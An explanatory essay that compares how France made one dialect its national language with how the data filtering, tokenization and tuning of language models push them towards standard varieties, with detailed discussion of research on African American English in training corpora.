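# Whose dialect becomes the default voice of a national language model

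## How a standard language is made and how a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one word after another, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Private companies built most of the widely used ones, but governments and public institutions now also pay for models meant to serve one country's language, institutions or values. Such a model has to write in some form of the national language, and that form depends on the texts its developers collect and the answers they reward.

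*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange constructed for its experiments. A user buys theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", explains that "the budget been canceled this month" and asks, "Do y'all have any tips?" The request is in African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own grammar. The Standard English version differs only in using *keeps*, *has been* and *you*. A chatbot will ordinarily reply in Standard English, referring to the sister "who keeps dragging you". The advice may be perfectly good, but the user wrote in one form of English and got another back without asking for it, and many readers will see nothing there that needs explaining.

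### Varieties, dialects and standards

*Variety* is the neutral word for any form of a language that a group shares, whether others call it a language, a dialect or a standard. A *dialect* is a variety that belongs to a region or social group and usually has no official status. A *standard language* is a variety that somebody has selected, that dictionaries and grammars record, and that schools and offices enforce. All speakers follow conventions, but only a standard language has institutions that enforce them, as Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi point out in *Versteasch du mi?* (2026; the title is South Tyrolean dialect for "Do you understand me?").

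A *register* is a style that suits a situation, within one variety of a language. A person writes to the tax office in one register and to a brother in another. A chatbot that answers a casual question formally has changed the register, whereas answering African American English in Standard English changes the variety. Because the two often change together, Kou and colleagues wrote their test requests in informal and formal Standard English as well as in the dialects.

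The difference between a dialect and a language is only partly linguistic. In *Dialect, Language, Nation*, Einar Haugen (1966) gave the example of Piedmontese, from north-western Italy. By every linguistic test it is a language distinct from both Italian and French, with a long tradition of writing and grammatical study. But because Tuscan became the standard of all Italy, Piedmontese counts as "only" a dialect. Haugen wrote that a dialect in this social sense is a language that nobody has taken the trouble to develop, and that every great language of today was once undeveloped.

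The *prestige variety* is the one that people consider the best or most correct, whether or not they speak it. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, argues that prestige belongs first to speakers and is then extended to the way they speak. On Milroy's account, people who communicate widely for a living, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, influence the standard more than the highest social classes do. Milroy's example is that the upper classes of Boston and New York had no effect on the pronunciation that American broadcasters adopted. Helge Sandøy, writing about Norway, distinguishes a prestigious variety that becomes the standard from a standard that acquires prestige afterwards.

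In some places, people for generations use one variety of a language for writing and formal occasions and another for everyday speech. Linguists call this *diglossia*, following Charles Ferguson's 1959 description. South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of northern Italy, comes close to it. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, some 300,000 people there speak dialect in daily life, while they speak Standard German mainly at school and with German-speaking tourists and use it for most formal writing, though they write to one another in dialect on WhatsApp. Because language models learn mostly from writing, diglossia can leave the everyday variety almost absent from their training data, however many people speak it.

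### Haugen's four steps

Haugen wanted to know how a vernacular, the ordinary speech of some group, becomes the standard of a nation. He identified four steps.

The first step is *selection*, in which the community has to choose a model for the norm. If an elite already has its own variety, that variety is almost always chosen. Among groups of equal standing, choosing one group's variety provokes the others, because it gives the chosen group "prestige as norm-bearers and a headstart in the race for power and position". Planners have sometimes tried to avoid this problem by building a new norm. They can reconstruct a common ancestor of the dialects, go back to old writings, or combine the most widely used forms. Haugen warned that these methods easily clash.

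*Codification* fixes the spelling, grammar and vocabulary of the chosen variety. Its ideal is "minimal variation in form", with one spelling for every word and one word for every meaning. *Elaboration* extends the variety to new uses, such as science, technical writing and government, towards an ideal of "maximal variation in function". The last step is *acceptance* by users, though a small and influential group is enough. Learning a standard takes effort, so its users must get something in return, such as a post, a position or membership of the nation. Haugen classified the four steps by whether they concern society or the language, and by whether they concern form or function.

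| | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Selection | Acceptance |
| Language | Codification | Elaboration |

Haugen later found "acceptance" too passive and by 1987 had replaced it with "implementation", the work that writers, institutions and governments do to spread a norm. Its main instrument is mass schooling, and France is the best-known case. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in *Dialect, language, nation*, trace these revisions and fault the original scheme for assuming that somebody at the top is in charge. Joseph had earlier distinguished *engineered* standardisation, in which a group consciously promotes a variety, from *circumstantial* standardisation, in which a variety becomes the norm as a by-product of other events, such as becoming the usual form for legal or religious prose.

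The distinction applies fairly well to language models. A chatbot can write Standard English because most of the available text is in Standard English, even if no one at the company ever discussed it. A ministry that commissions a model to protect the national variety is engineering the language.

### The ideology of the standard

Once a standard exists, it changes how people think about language in general. *Standard language ideology* is the belief that one uniform variety is correct and neutral and that the others are faulty. People who hold it seldom see it as a belief. In Milroy's example, English speakers find it obvious that *I saw it* is right and *I seen it* is wrong, and if pressed they may explain that *seen* is a participle. Milroy replies that this explanation comes after the fact, because *I seen it* would be correct if the standard had settled on *seen*. Spelling is similarly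 arbitrary. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*, but *sope* is now a mistake. Milroy calls the standard itself "an idea in the mind rather than a fully achieved reality", since no one speaks it without variation.

Milroy grants that a standard language is useful in the way that standard weights and measures are, and that it is understood over a far wider area than any local dialect. But uniformity requires only that one form be adopted. The ideas that it should be the form used by better-off people, and that everyone else is wrong, come from the ideology.

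Rosina Lippi-Green defines standard language ideology as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language" and examines institutions that promote it, including schools, the media and the courts. *The standard language myth* (Lippi-Green, 1997) shows how dictionaries also contribute, using the example of a Merriam-Webster dictionary that defined Standard English by the usage of "the educated" without saying who they were. The dictionary's pronunciation editor listened to talk shows, interviews, news and weather reports to establish how such people pronounce words. Lippi-Green accepts that a dictionary may have to take some social group as its model, but denies that this choice is objective, because the editor has ranked social groups by their authority over the language. People who assemble text for a language model could be said to make a similar ranking.

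The ideology also determines who has to make the effort when communication fails. In *Language subordination*, Barrett, Cramer and McGowan (2023) describe understanding as a burden that speaker and listener normally share. A listener who thinks the other person speaks incorrectly feels entitled to refuse their share. Chatbot users can also be left to make the extra effort. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) use the term "digital code switching" for the practice of rewriting questions in the standard because one expects a better answer.

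### How developers train a language model

A language model is trained in stages, each of which can favor one variety of a language over others. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that standard language ideology enters when developers select text, when they filter it, and when they tune the model on human judgments. The size of the effect at each stage is an empirical question, and measuring it requires distinguishing the stages first.

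**Collecting a corpus.** The corpus is the body of text from which the model learns. Most of it comes from the web, and developers add books, academic papers and reference works. Following the linguist Britta Schneider, Platzgummer and colleagues argue that universal schooling in standard languages made language models possible, because it produced large amounts of text that was uniform enough to model statistically. The corpus therefore contains a lot of text in the varieties people publish in and very little in those they mainly speak.

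In language identification, a program called a classifier labels each page with a language, and the label determines which corpus the page joins, if any. The labels come from a fixed list. Many catalogues of language data use the international ISO 639 codes, which have no entry for South Tyrolean and place it under Bavarian. Text in a variety without its own label is liable to end up under a neighbouring language, often the standard, or in no corpus.

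Next, a quality filter removes pages it rates as poor. Some filters apply simple rules, for example about length, repetition or forbidden words. Others are classifiers that developers have trained on pages they consider good. If those pages are edited prose in the standard language, the classifier can give pages written in a dialect lower scores because of their spelling and grammar.

**Tokenizing.** Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Most current models use some form of *byte pair encoding*, which starts from very small pieces, such as single characters, and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until it has filled a vocabulary of a fixed size. Common words end up whole or in a few sensible parts, and rare ones in fragments. Platzgummer and colleagues show this with the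 tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model. It cuts *tokenization* into *token* and *ization*, but cuts the Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*, splitting letter pairs that belong together. Dialect spellings that are rare in the sample are also cut into fragments, so the user pays more where the provider charges by the token, and the same conversation uses up more of the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once.

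In *pretraining*, the developers then run the model through the corpus. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty. Because training is designed to reduce the total penalty over the whole corpus, a small improvement per token on the standard language can outweigh a large one on a dialect that rarely appears. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant.

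**Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example questions paired with good answers written by people or other models. If all the answers are in the standard language, the model learns to answer in it, whatever variety the question is in.

**Preference tuning.** In the last of these stages, people, or a model in their place, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers can use these judgments in two ways. They can train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning (trial and error) until its answers score higher. Or they can use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. For each of the two answers, it computes the ratio of the answer's current probability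 to its probability under the frozen copy, and it changes the weights so that this ratio rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The logarithm of the ratio replaces the reward model's score.

Raters who mistake dialect grammar for carelessness will mark it down, and either method then moves the assistant towards the standard language. Even raters who aren't hostile to dialect can mark it down. Ugwuanyi observes that companies typically instruct raters to put correctness and consistency first, so that people can mark down the variety they speak at home.

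### Understanding, writing on request and the default voice

Discussions of language models and dialect often run together three abilities that need separate tests.

To test whether a model understands a dialect, researchers ask it the same question in the dialect and in the standard language and compare the answers. The difference in performance is called the *dialect gap*, and researchers have measured it for several languages. Smith and colleagues give an example of failure in which someone writes a letter in Indian English declining an invitation to speak at a seminar, then asks ChatGPT to answer it. ChatGPT writes another letter declining the invitation.

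*Writing a dialect when asked* is a different skill, and the people who speak the dialect are the right ones to judge it. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment by the linguist Maria Kuteeva in which ChatGPT was asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. It filled the abstract with features of Nigerian Pidgin, which is not how Nigerian academics write. Smith and colleagues see no safe option for developers, because a model that imitates dialects may caricature their speakers, while one that refuses helps make the dialects less visible.

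The *default voice* is the variety and register in which a model writes when nobody has asked for a particular one. The reply about the theatre tickets was in the model's default voice. The advice was to the point, so the model had evidently understood the question, but the reply doesn't show whether the model could have answered in African American English. It is also unclear whether the user would have wanted that, and Kou and colleagues leave the choice to the speakers of each variety.

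### What makes a model national

A language model can be national in its funding, its corpus or its purpose. A state may pay for the work or lend its supercomputers. The developers may give special weight to the country's own text, from newspapers, libraries, parliaments or courts. The model may be meant to serve the country's schools and offices, protect its language, or reflect values that its people are supposed to share. A model can be national in only some of these respects, and people often call such models "sovereign" without saying which they mean. Platzgummer and colleagues welcome public money as a counterweight to the English-centred models of large companies, but they also note that many of the states now promoting linguistic diversity long suppressed it at home.

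Many national models are built on foreign ones, because pretraining is by far the most expensive stage. A team with a modest budget will often take a base model whose weights a foreign company or laboratory has published, continue pretraining it on national text, and then do its own fine-tuning and preference tuning. The team inherits the foreign tokenizer, which it can replace only with a good deal of further training, and the effects of the foreign developer's text filtering. It still writes the example answers and instructs the raters, which gives it considerable power over the default voice. It has much less control over how well the model understands the country's dialects, because that depends heavily on text that others collected or discarded before the project began.

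## France: how the state made one dialect the national language

France is the best-documented case of a state promoting one variety over all the others. French began as the dialect of Paris and the surrounding region, one of several related northern dialects. People in the south spoke Occitan, a separate Romance language, and the outer regions of present-day France had Breton, Basque, Catalan, Flemish, Corsican and Alsatian. The crown made French the written language of the courts in 1539, but no government made a sustained effort to teach French to everyone until the nineteenth century.

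### What the ordinance of 1539 required

Francis I issued the Ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts in August 1539. Only two of its 192 articles deal with language. Article 110 orders the courts to write judgments so clearly that nobody needs to ask what they mean. Article 111 requires judgments, contracts, wills and other legal acts to be in "langage maternel françois", the French mother tongue, "and not otherwise". The reason given in the article is that Latin words had caused misunderstandings (text reprinted by INSEI, a French institute for inclusive education).

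Scholars have long disagreed about what "French mother tongue" meant, and Martel (2001), in *Autour de Villers-Cotterêts*, traces the debate through the twentieth century. Ferdinand Brunot, the historian of the French language, took the phrase to mean only the king's French. Henri Peyre, in a 1933 law thesis, took it to cover any language spoken by the king's native subjects, so a southern notary could have kept writing in Occitan. The sixteenth-century jurist Pierre Rebuffe had already supported this reading, reasoning that if the king wanted his subjects to understand judgments, courts in the south would have to use Occitan.

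Martel agrees with Brunot, partly because earlier kings had allowed local languages. An ordinance of 1510 accepted the "language of the country", and one of 1535 asked for criminal trials in French "or at least" in the local vernacular. The 1539 ordinance dropped this alternative. The earlier permissions had all applied to the Occitan-speaking south, because clerks elsewhere already wrote French or Latin. Breton, for instance, had never been a language of administration. Occitan was therefore the only living language that lost a legal position in 1539, although the ordinance does not mention it.

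The ordinance applied to documents, not speech. It set no penalty and provided no teachers, and Montpellier's town administration was still writing some Occitan in the 1560s. According to an old anecdote, a delegation from Provence had to make its protest in French. The king replied that the common people could keep their language, but that men in public office should stand above their inferiors in speech as they did in dress. Peyre dismissed the story as a tall tale, but Martel thinks it describes the policy well because the crown wanted diglossia, with French for people in authority and other languages for everyone else.

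### The Academy and the Revolution

Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, founded the Académie française in 1635 to give the language fixed rules. Its first dictionary appeared in 1694. Claude de Vaugelas, an early member, defined good usage as the speech of the soundest part of the court, in agreement with the soundest authors. His only test of soundness was the company a speaker kept. The Academy thus codified a very small group's usage, which most of the king's subjects had no occasion to learn.

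The Revolution made language a concern of the state, since citizens were now supposed to vote, hold office and obey laws that they had read. In January 1790 the National Assembly ordered its decrees translated into local languages. That August Henri Grégoire, a priest and deputy, sent a questionnaire about these languages to correspondents across the country. De Lage Landen (2024) reprints a reply from French Flanders, in which a priest called Andries explains that Flemish is a language in its own right, used from the river Aa to the Dutch provinces. Grégoire nevertheless counted Flemish, Breton and Basque as *patois*, the dismissive French word for rural speech.

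By 1794 France was at war, and its leaders had come to see the country's other languages as a danger. In January Bertrand Barère, in his *Rapport du comité de salut public sur les idiomes*, accused foreign monarchs of exploiting people who did not speak French. The Convention, the revolutionary parliament, then voted to send French teachers to the departments where people knew the language least.

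On 4 June, Grégoire presented his own findings in the *Rapport du représentant Grégoire sur la nécessité d’établir l’uniformité de la langue*. He estimated that at least six million French people did not know the national language and that as many again could barely hold a conversation in it. He put the number who spoke it "purely" at no more than three million, and thought fewer could write it correctly. By his estimate, people spoke French exclusively in only about 15 departments. These numbers are famous, but Grégoire did not show how he calculated them. France had about 28 million people, so his categories leave out nearly half the population, who presumably spoke French that he did not consider pure.

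His best argument was about equality. If people who could not write French took public office, they would draft confused documents that put citizens' rights at risk. If their ignorance kept them out of office, a small educated class would govern and the aristocracy would return. He also reported that people in some communes had believed *décret* could only mean an arrest warrant. He thought that translating the laws would be slow and expensive, and that most dialects had no political vocabulary. But in the same passage he admitted that French itself barely had one. Languages acquire such words when people use them for politics, a process Haugen called elaboration.

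Grégoire also recorded an objection from southerners that all of France would probably be speaking the language of the troubadours if the seat of government had been south of the Loire. He answered by naming Pascal, Fénelon and Rousseau, which is an argument about literary merit and doesn't address the point about geography.

He said he preferred persuasion to command, but some of his proposals were coercive. He wanted town councils to debate only in French, and he suggested that couples should have to prove they could read, write and speak it before they married. The Convention applauded and asked its education committee to plan a new grammar and vocabulary. When it voted to print the report, a deputy named Louis Roux asked for a translation into every patois, which his colleagues at first took for a joke.

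A decree of 20 July 1794 finally threatened officials with prison if they drew up public acts in any language other than French. The Convention suspended the decree within weeks, but the justice ministry still relied on it in the twenty-first century to refuse bilingual family record books, until a 2017 law ended the practice. This history appears in the parliamentary papers collected in the Ministère de la Culture's *Protection patrimoniale et promotion des langues régionales* (2021).

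### Schools, roads and the spread of French

The laws of 1881 and 1882, named after the education minister Jules Ferry, made primary schooling free, secular and compulsory. The model school rules of the period stated that only French was in use in the school. Martel points out that this rule, like the ordinance of 1539, does not name what it excludes.

In several regions teachers enforced the rule with a token, such as a piece of wood or an old clog. A pupil caught speaking the local language had to carry it until he caught somebody else, and whoever held it at the end of the day was punished. The practice was older than Ferry's laws, and no national law prescribed it. Many teachers also used the local language to explain lessons. But the token made pupils inform on one another, and people remembered it for the rest of their lives.

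*Peasants into Frenchmen* (Weber 1976), the best-known account of what followed, argues that France became a nation much later than people commonly suppose. For a century after the Revolution, millions of peasants lived much as earlier generations had. Between 1870 and 1914, local roads and railways, schools, and military service broke up this way of life. In Weber's view, French spread when villagers gained reasons to use it, such as a job in town or a letter from a son in the army, and schools alone would have achieved much less.

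Historians have disputed Weber's argument ever since. Nathanael Robinson, a former student of Weber's, noted in a comment on History News Network's *Frenchmen and Peasants* (2005) that cultural historians wanted to date national consciousness earlier. The objection matters here because a person could feel French, and take part in French politics, without speaking much French. Hüser (2001), in *Bauern und Franzosen, Integration und Eigensinn*, reviews the debate and finds Weber's book more cautious than its headline claims suggest, and more nuanced than some later scholars made it look when they wanted a contrast for their own results.

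A census that divided people only into those who spoke French and those who did not would have had trouble classifying people who fell in between. MercatorNet's *From tribes to a nation* retells one of Weber's examples. When an imperial prosecutor questioned Bernadette Soubirous in French in 1858 about her visions at Lourdes, she understood him well enough but answered in patois.

### The law since 1951

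The Deixonne law of 1951 allowed state schools to offer Breton, Basque, Catalan and Occitan as optional subjects. It left out Corsican, Alsatian and Flemish, which legislators regarded as forms of foreign languages. Grégoire had classed Flemish among the patois of France, but the 1951 law excluded it because of its connection with Dutch.

In 1992 Parliament added a sentence to article 2 of the constitution: "The language of the Republic is French." Peio Dufau, a Basque deputy, says the purpose was to protect French against English, but the Constitutional Council's interpretation made the sentence an obstacle to regional languages (cited in Agence Bretagne Presse, *Les députés Paul Molac et Peio Dufau ont déposé une proposition*, 2026). Parliament invoked the same constitutional status in a 1994 law requiring French in advertising and at work, largely to counter English, so NPLD (2024), a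 European network that campaigns for smaller languages, exaggerates when it claims that the state has used the article only against regional languages. But the article has also hindered those languages. France signed the European charter on regional and minority languages in 1999, but the Council objected and France has never ratified it.

Article 75-1, which Parliament added in 2008, declares that regional languages "belong to the heritage of France". The Council has held that this gives their speakers no new rights. This had practical consequences in 2021, after Parliament passed a bill by Paul Molac, a Breton deputy, to protect and promote the languages. The deputies who challenged it objected only to a clause on school funding, but the Council upheld that clause and, on its own initiative, struck down two others.

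One clause allowed public schools to teach by immersion, which the decision, reprinted by the Ministère de la Culture, describes as using a regional language as the main language of teaching and of communication within the school. The Council found this clause unconstitutional because Article 2 requires public services to use French. The other clause would have let civil registers use the accents and other marks of regional spelling, which the Council considered a right to use a language other than French in dealings with the administration. Schools may therefore teach Breton as a subject and teach partly in it, but a public school may not use it as the main language.

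The ruling caused an uproar. Five days later President Macron declared that nothing should hinder immersion teaching, as AFP's *Langues régionales* (2021) reported. According to Larvol, a researcher at Rennes, it later turned out that the ruling concerned only bilingual streams in public schools. Since then the state has made further concessions without settling the constitutional question. From 2028 pupils who have studied a specialist subject in a regional language for two years may take the baccalauréat exam for that subject in the same language, as franceinfo's *Une épreuve de spécialité du baccalauréat pourra être passée en langue régionale* (2026) reported. In October 2026 Molac and Dufau proposed amending article 2.

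### Bourdieu's linguistic market

Historians disagree about why people gave up their languages. Brunot's pupil Auguste Brun credited the state, and faulted the monarchy for not doing more. Lucien Febvre instead credited French civilisation, which he thought southerners had joined in a "free and joyful" spirit. Martel distrusts Febvre's account because the only opinions that survive from the sixteenth century are those of the elite, who had the most to gain from the king's language.

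In 1982 the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu explained the shift to French by comparing speech to goods on a market, rather than by appealing to force or joy. What people say can earn them attention, respect or a job, depending on who they are and how they say it. As long as villagers deal mainly with each other, the village is its own market and its dialect keeps its value there. Once schools award certificates for French and employers ask for them, these local markets merge into one, and the dialect loses value even where everybody speaks it. Parents who then bring up their children in French are responding sensibly to a market they do not control.

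Bourdieu's central claim is that such a market spreads *recognition* of the norm much more widely than *command* of it. Schooling teaches nearly everyone that correct French exists and that they do not quite speak it, so they correct themselves, overcorrect or keep quiet without being ordered to. In his well-known example, a newspaper praised a mayor of Pau for addressing a crowd in Béarnais, the local form of Occitan. The gesture was charming because everybody knew that the mayor spoke perfect French, and a farmer who spoke the same Béarnais would have earned no praise.

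Grégoire's report gives an example of the social value of French changing. He wrote that in Périgueux it had been shameful some twenty years earlier to *francimander*, or speak French, and that soon it would be shameful to speak anything else. The example supports Bourdieu but also shows a limit to his argument, because a local community can resist the standard language and penalise its use for a long time. The wider finding has held up reasonably well. Platzgummer and colleagues cite research showing that more people accept standard languages as the "best" language than use them.

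### What a common language gave people

The spread of French brought gains as well as losses. A peasant who knew no French could not check a contract, follow a trial or read a newspaper from the capital, and depended on somebody who could. People with power had noticed this, including an eighteenth-century royal official in Gascony, quoted by Brun, who thought it better not to educate the common people because education would stop them from resigning themselves to their lot. Grégoire was right that leaving people to their dialect could be a way of keeping them in their place.

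Many parents wanted their children to learn French because it led to jobs in the railways, the postal service and teaching, and offered a way out of farm labour. They had little need for schools to teach the local language, since children learned it at home. It is much harder to say how many parents also wanted schools to eradicate it.

The case for teaching everyone French is strong, but it does not justify removing the other languages. Dialect shut people out of the courts because the courts worked in French. In 1790 the Assembly tried to open them through translation, an approach Grégoire rejected mainly because of cost and vocabulary. Bernadette Soubirous understood officials in one language and answered them in another, which suggests that people could learn French without giving up the language they already spoke.

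### Does the comparison with language models hold?

Britta Schneider connects this history to language technology most directly. In *Multilingualism and AI* (2022), she argues that writing and print heavily shaped the idea of a language as a uniform system with clear borders. Printing spread national norms, schools taught them, and the usage of powerful people came to sound like a "voice from nowhere", belonging to no region or class. Language models depend on the uniform text that resulted. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, her later work adds phonetic spelling and linguistic nationalism to the conditions that made these models possible.

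Statistical training can also make usage more uniform than it was in the training text. Schneider cites an experiment on English–Spanish translation in which human translators rendered *picture* as *imagen* about 80 per cent of the time, while the machine did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. No academy had ruled out the other words, but the system almost stopped producing them because they were less frequent.

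Schneider nevertheless sees a difference in purpose. National schooling was meant to make a population speak alike, while companies want products that work and make money, and don't plan to teach users correct speech. A form becomes "correct" because it is frequent in the data a company can collect. She was writing before ChatGPT, about voice assistants and early language models. The contrast has weakened a little now that companies, as Ugwuanyi observed, typically tell raters to value correctness.

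State funding further weakens Schneider's contrast. A government that pays for a model to protect the national language, and puts that model into schools and offices, has a purpose much like Ferry's. It may not want to harm any dialect. The usual worry is the dominance of English, as it was in 1992, but article 2 shows that a measure against a foreign language can also restrict languages at home. Most such governments, though, are not trying to make their populations speak only one language, so the contrast still partly holds.

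Selection is the step in the French process with the closest counterpart in building a language model. Developers choosing texts and example answers can mistake a small group's usage for good usage in general, as Vaugelas did. Schneider gives the example of Wikipedia, a common source of training text whose contributors are disproportionately young, educated men. A corpus can also exclude a language without naming it, as the 1539 ordinance did, because a variety with no label in a catalogue of languages can disappear from the corpus. This usually happens through oversight, whereas Martel suspects the ordinance's drafters of cunning.

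Codification corresponds to the instructions for raters and to the regularities that training leaves in the model's weights. The comparison is looser here. Grégoire could open the Academy's dictionary, find technical terms missing and complain in Parliament. Researchers can't look up which forms a model favours in its weights, so they have to infer them from its output.

French children had to attend school, and the school could punish them for their speech. Training a language model involves no such compulsion. A Breton speaker can ignore a chatbot, or write to it in Breton and risk nothing worse than a poor answer. That would change if a ministry made a model the only way to apply for a benefit, or used one to mark school essays, but the compulsion would then come from the ministry's rules.

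Bourdieu's market, however, can work without compulsion, as when people rewrite their questions in the standard to get better answers. Schneider describes interviews with six Turkish speakers in Germany, some of whom preferred to use voice assistants in English because the English versions worked better. One found it odd to hear Turkish from Siri: "you are Apple, why are you speaking to me in Turkish?" Schneider infers a feedback loop in which such choices give companies more English data, which further improves the English versions. Six interviews are too few to establish that, and Platzgummer and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that models may reinforce informal forms if people write informally more often than they write the standard they admire.

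Another difference is the effort and expense of using more than one language. A classroom teacher has limited time and generally teaches in one language, and Grégoire thought that translating the laws into thirty patois would slow down the state. A model can answer one person in French and the next in Occitan at little extra expense, if its developers had enough Occitan to train it on.

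## African American English: what filtering, tokenizing and pretraining do to a dialect

Researchers have studied African American English in language model training in more detail than any other dialect. They also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language. Not all African Americans speak it, and some people who are not Black do. Its grammar makes distinctions that Standard English lacks. In *he be driving*, for example, *be* means that he drives habitually. Speakers can also leave out *is*, as in *he at home*. People write the dialect too, especially on social media, so developers can collect that text or discard it.

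### The first quality filters

Developers who build a quality filter have to decide what good text looks like. For GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum site Reddit as good examples, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from a random sample of the web. The classifier gave each word or short phrase a weight, added up the weights for a page, and converted the total into a probability that the page belonged with the good examples.

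In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Because each school has an address, they could compare the scores with census data. Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

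Each of these effects was small. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and using *I* or *you* lowered the score by about five points. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

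Gururangan and colleagues' results make a penalty on dialect likely but don't measure one, because their main analysis looked at where the writers went to school, not which dialect they used. A pupil in a poor rural district may well write Standard English for the school newspaper. Other researchers sometimes overstate the study by citing it as proof that filters reject non-standard varieties, as Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) do in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*.

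Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They studied C4, a corpus of 365 million web pages that Google researchers had extracted from a 2019 copy of the web. To remove offensive material, the researchers had dropped every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine. The list included a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so a page could be dropped because of a friendly conversation that used the word.

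Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier trained to link the words in 60 million tweets to the census make-up of the places they were sent from. By this estimate, the blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in English associated with Hispanic areas, but only 6.2 per cent of those in English associated with white areas. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the remaining pages. The list was also poor at identifying obscenity. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

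### How much of the dialect is really there?

These figures depend on the accuracy of the classifier, which *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in about 45 per cent of the texts where the classifier had given the label a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those where the probability was 90 per cent or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

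C4 therefore probably contains even less of the dialect than 0.07 per cent suggests, unless the classifier also missed a good deal of it. The 42 per cent is uncertain for the same reason, since some of the removed pages must have been about hip-hop but not written in the dialect. But Deas and colleagues also used a second program, which looks for 17 grammatical constructions and ignores names and topics. All 17 were less frequent after the blocklist was applied, which supports Dodge and colleagues' conclusion, though not their exact figure.

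The text that remains is often a poor sample of how people talk. The readers found dialect features in some of the C4 texts, but they thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51 per cent of those. Most of the doubtful texts looked machine-made, but some came from companies trying to sound cool on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12 per cent of the pages labelled as African American English shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are a genuine use of the dialect, but people rarely write that way when they want help with something like a tax form. A model that learns the dialect from such text could easily produce the caricatures that Smith and colleagues feared.

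### What filters do now

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for training text and describes three common ways to filter for it. One compares a page with reference texts, as OpenAI's filter did. Another trains a small language model on the reference texts and drops pages that the model predicts badly. A newer method uses a large language model to rate the pages. Some developers also keep a random share of low-scoring pages, since no set of reference texts covers everything worth reading.

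The corpus FineWeb-Edu used the rating method. Its makers had the model Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce those ratings across the web with less computation. The DataComp-LM project tested a classifier whose examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Such filters favor pages that teach something or answer a question, which sounds fairer to dialects than favoring pages that resemble Wikipedia.

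Deas and colleagues tested 16 older and newer filters on web texts in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen scored the African American English texts lower. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, so changing the reference texts will not have a predictable effect. The researchers selected the test texts with the same unreliable classifier, and part of the difference may come from pages that only list rappers' names.

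In a second test, Deas and colleagues avoided this problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of African American English conversation above tweets and song lyrics, which suggests that the filters respond to genre as well as grammar. But few such transcripts are available online. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

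The differences between corpora are still large. In a sample of FineWeb, a general web corpus, the classifier labelled about 0.03 per cent of pages as African American English. In FineWeb-Edu, the subset its makers kept as educational, the share was 0.0009 per cent, about a thirtieth as much. This comparison exaggerates the loss of real dialect, because a filter for educational pages would rightly drop a list of song titles. The corpora behind GPT-4o and other commercial models are closed, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the count on them.

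Developers also face little pressure to notice. They often choose between filters by training models on the filtered text and comparing their scores on standard tests, which consist of material like exam questions and video captions. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests contain hardly any dialect. A filter that removes all dialect can therefore get the highest score.

### Putting the same content in two varieties

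To measure what happens to a dialect after filtering, researchers need texts that say the same thing in the dialect and in the standard. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a collection, ReDial, with 1,216 pairs of problems from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The researchers hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite the problems so that they sounded natural and kept every number and condition. Only people with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. Another speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that nothing essential had changed, with GPT-4o as an additional check. Faulty versions went back for correction.

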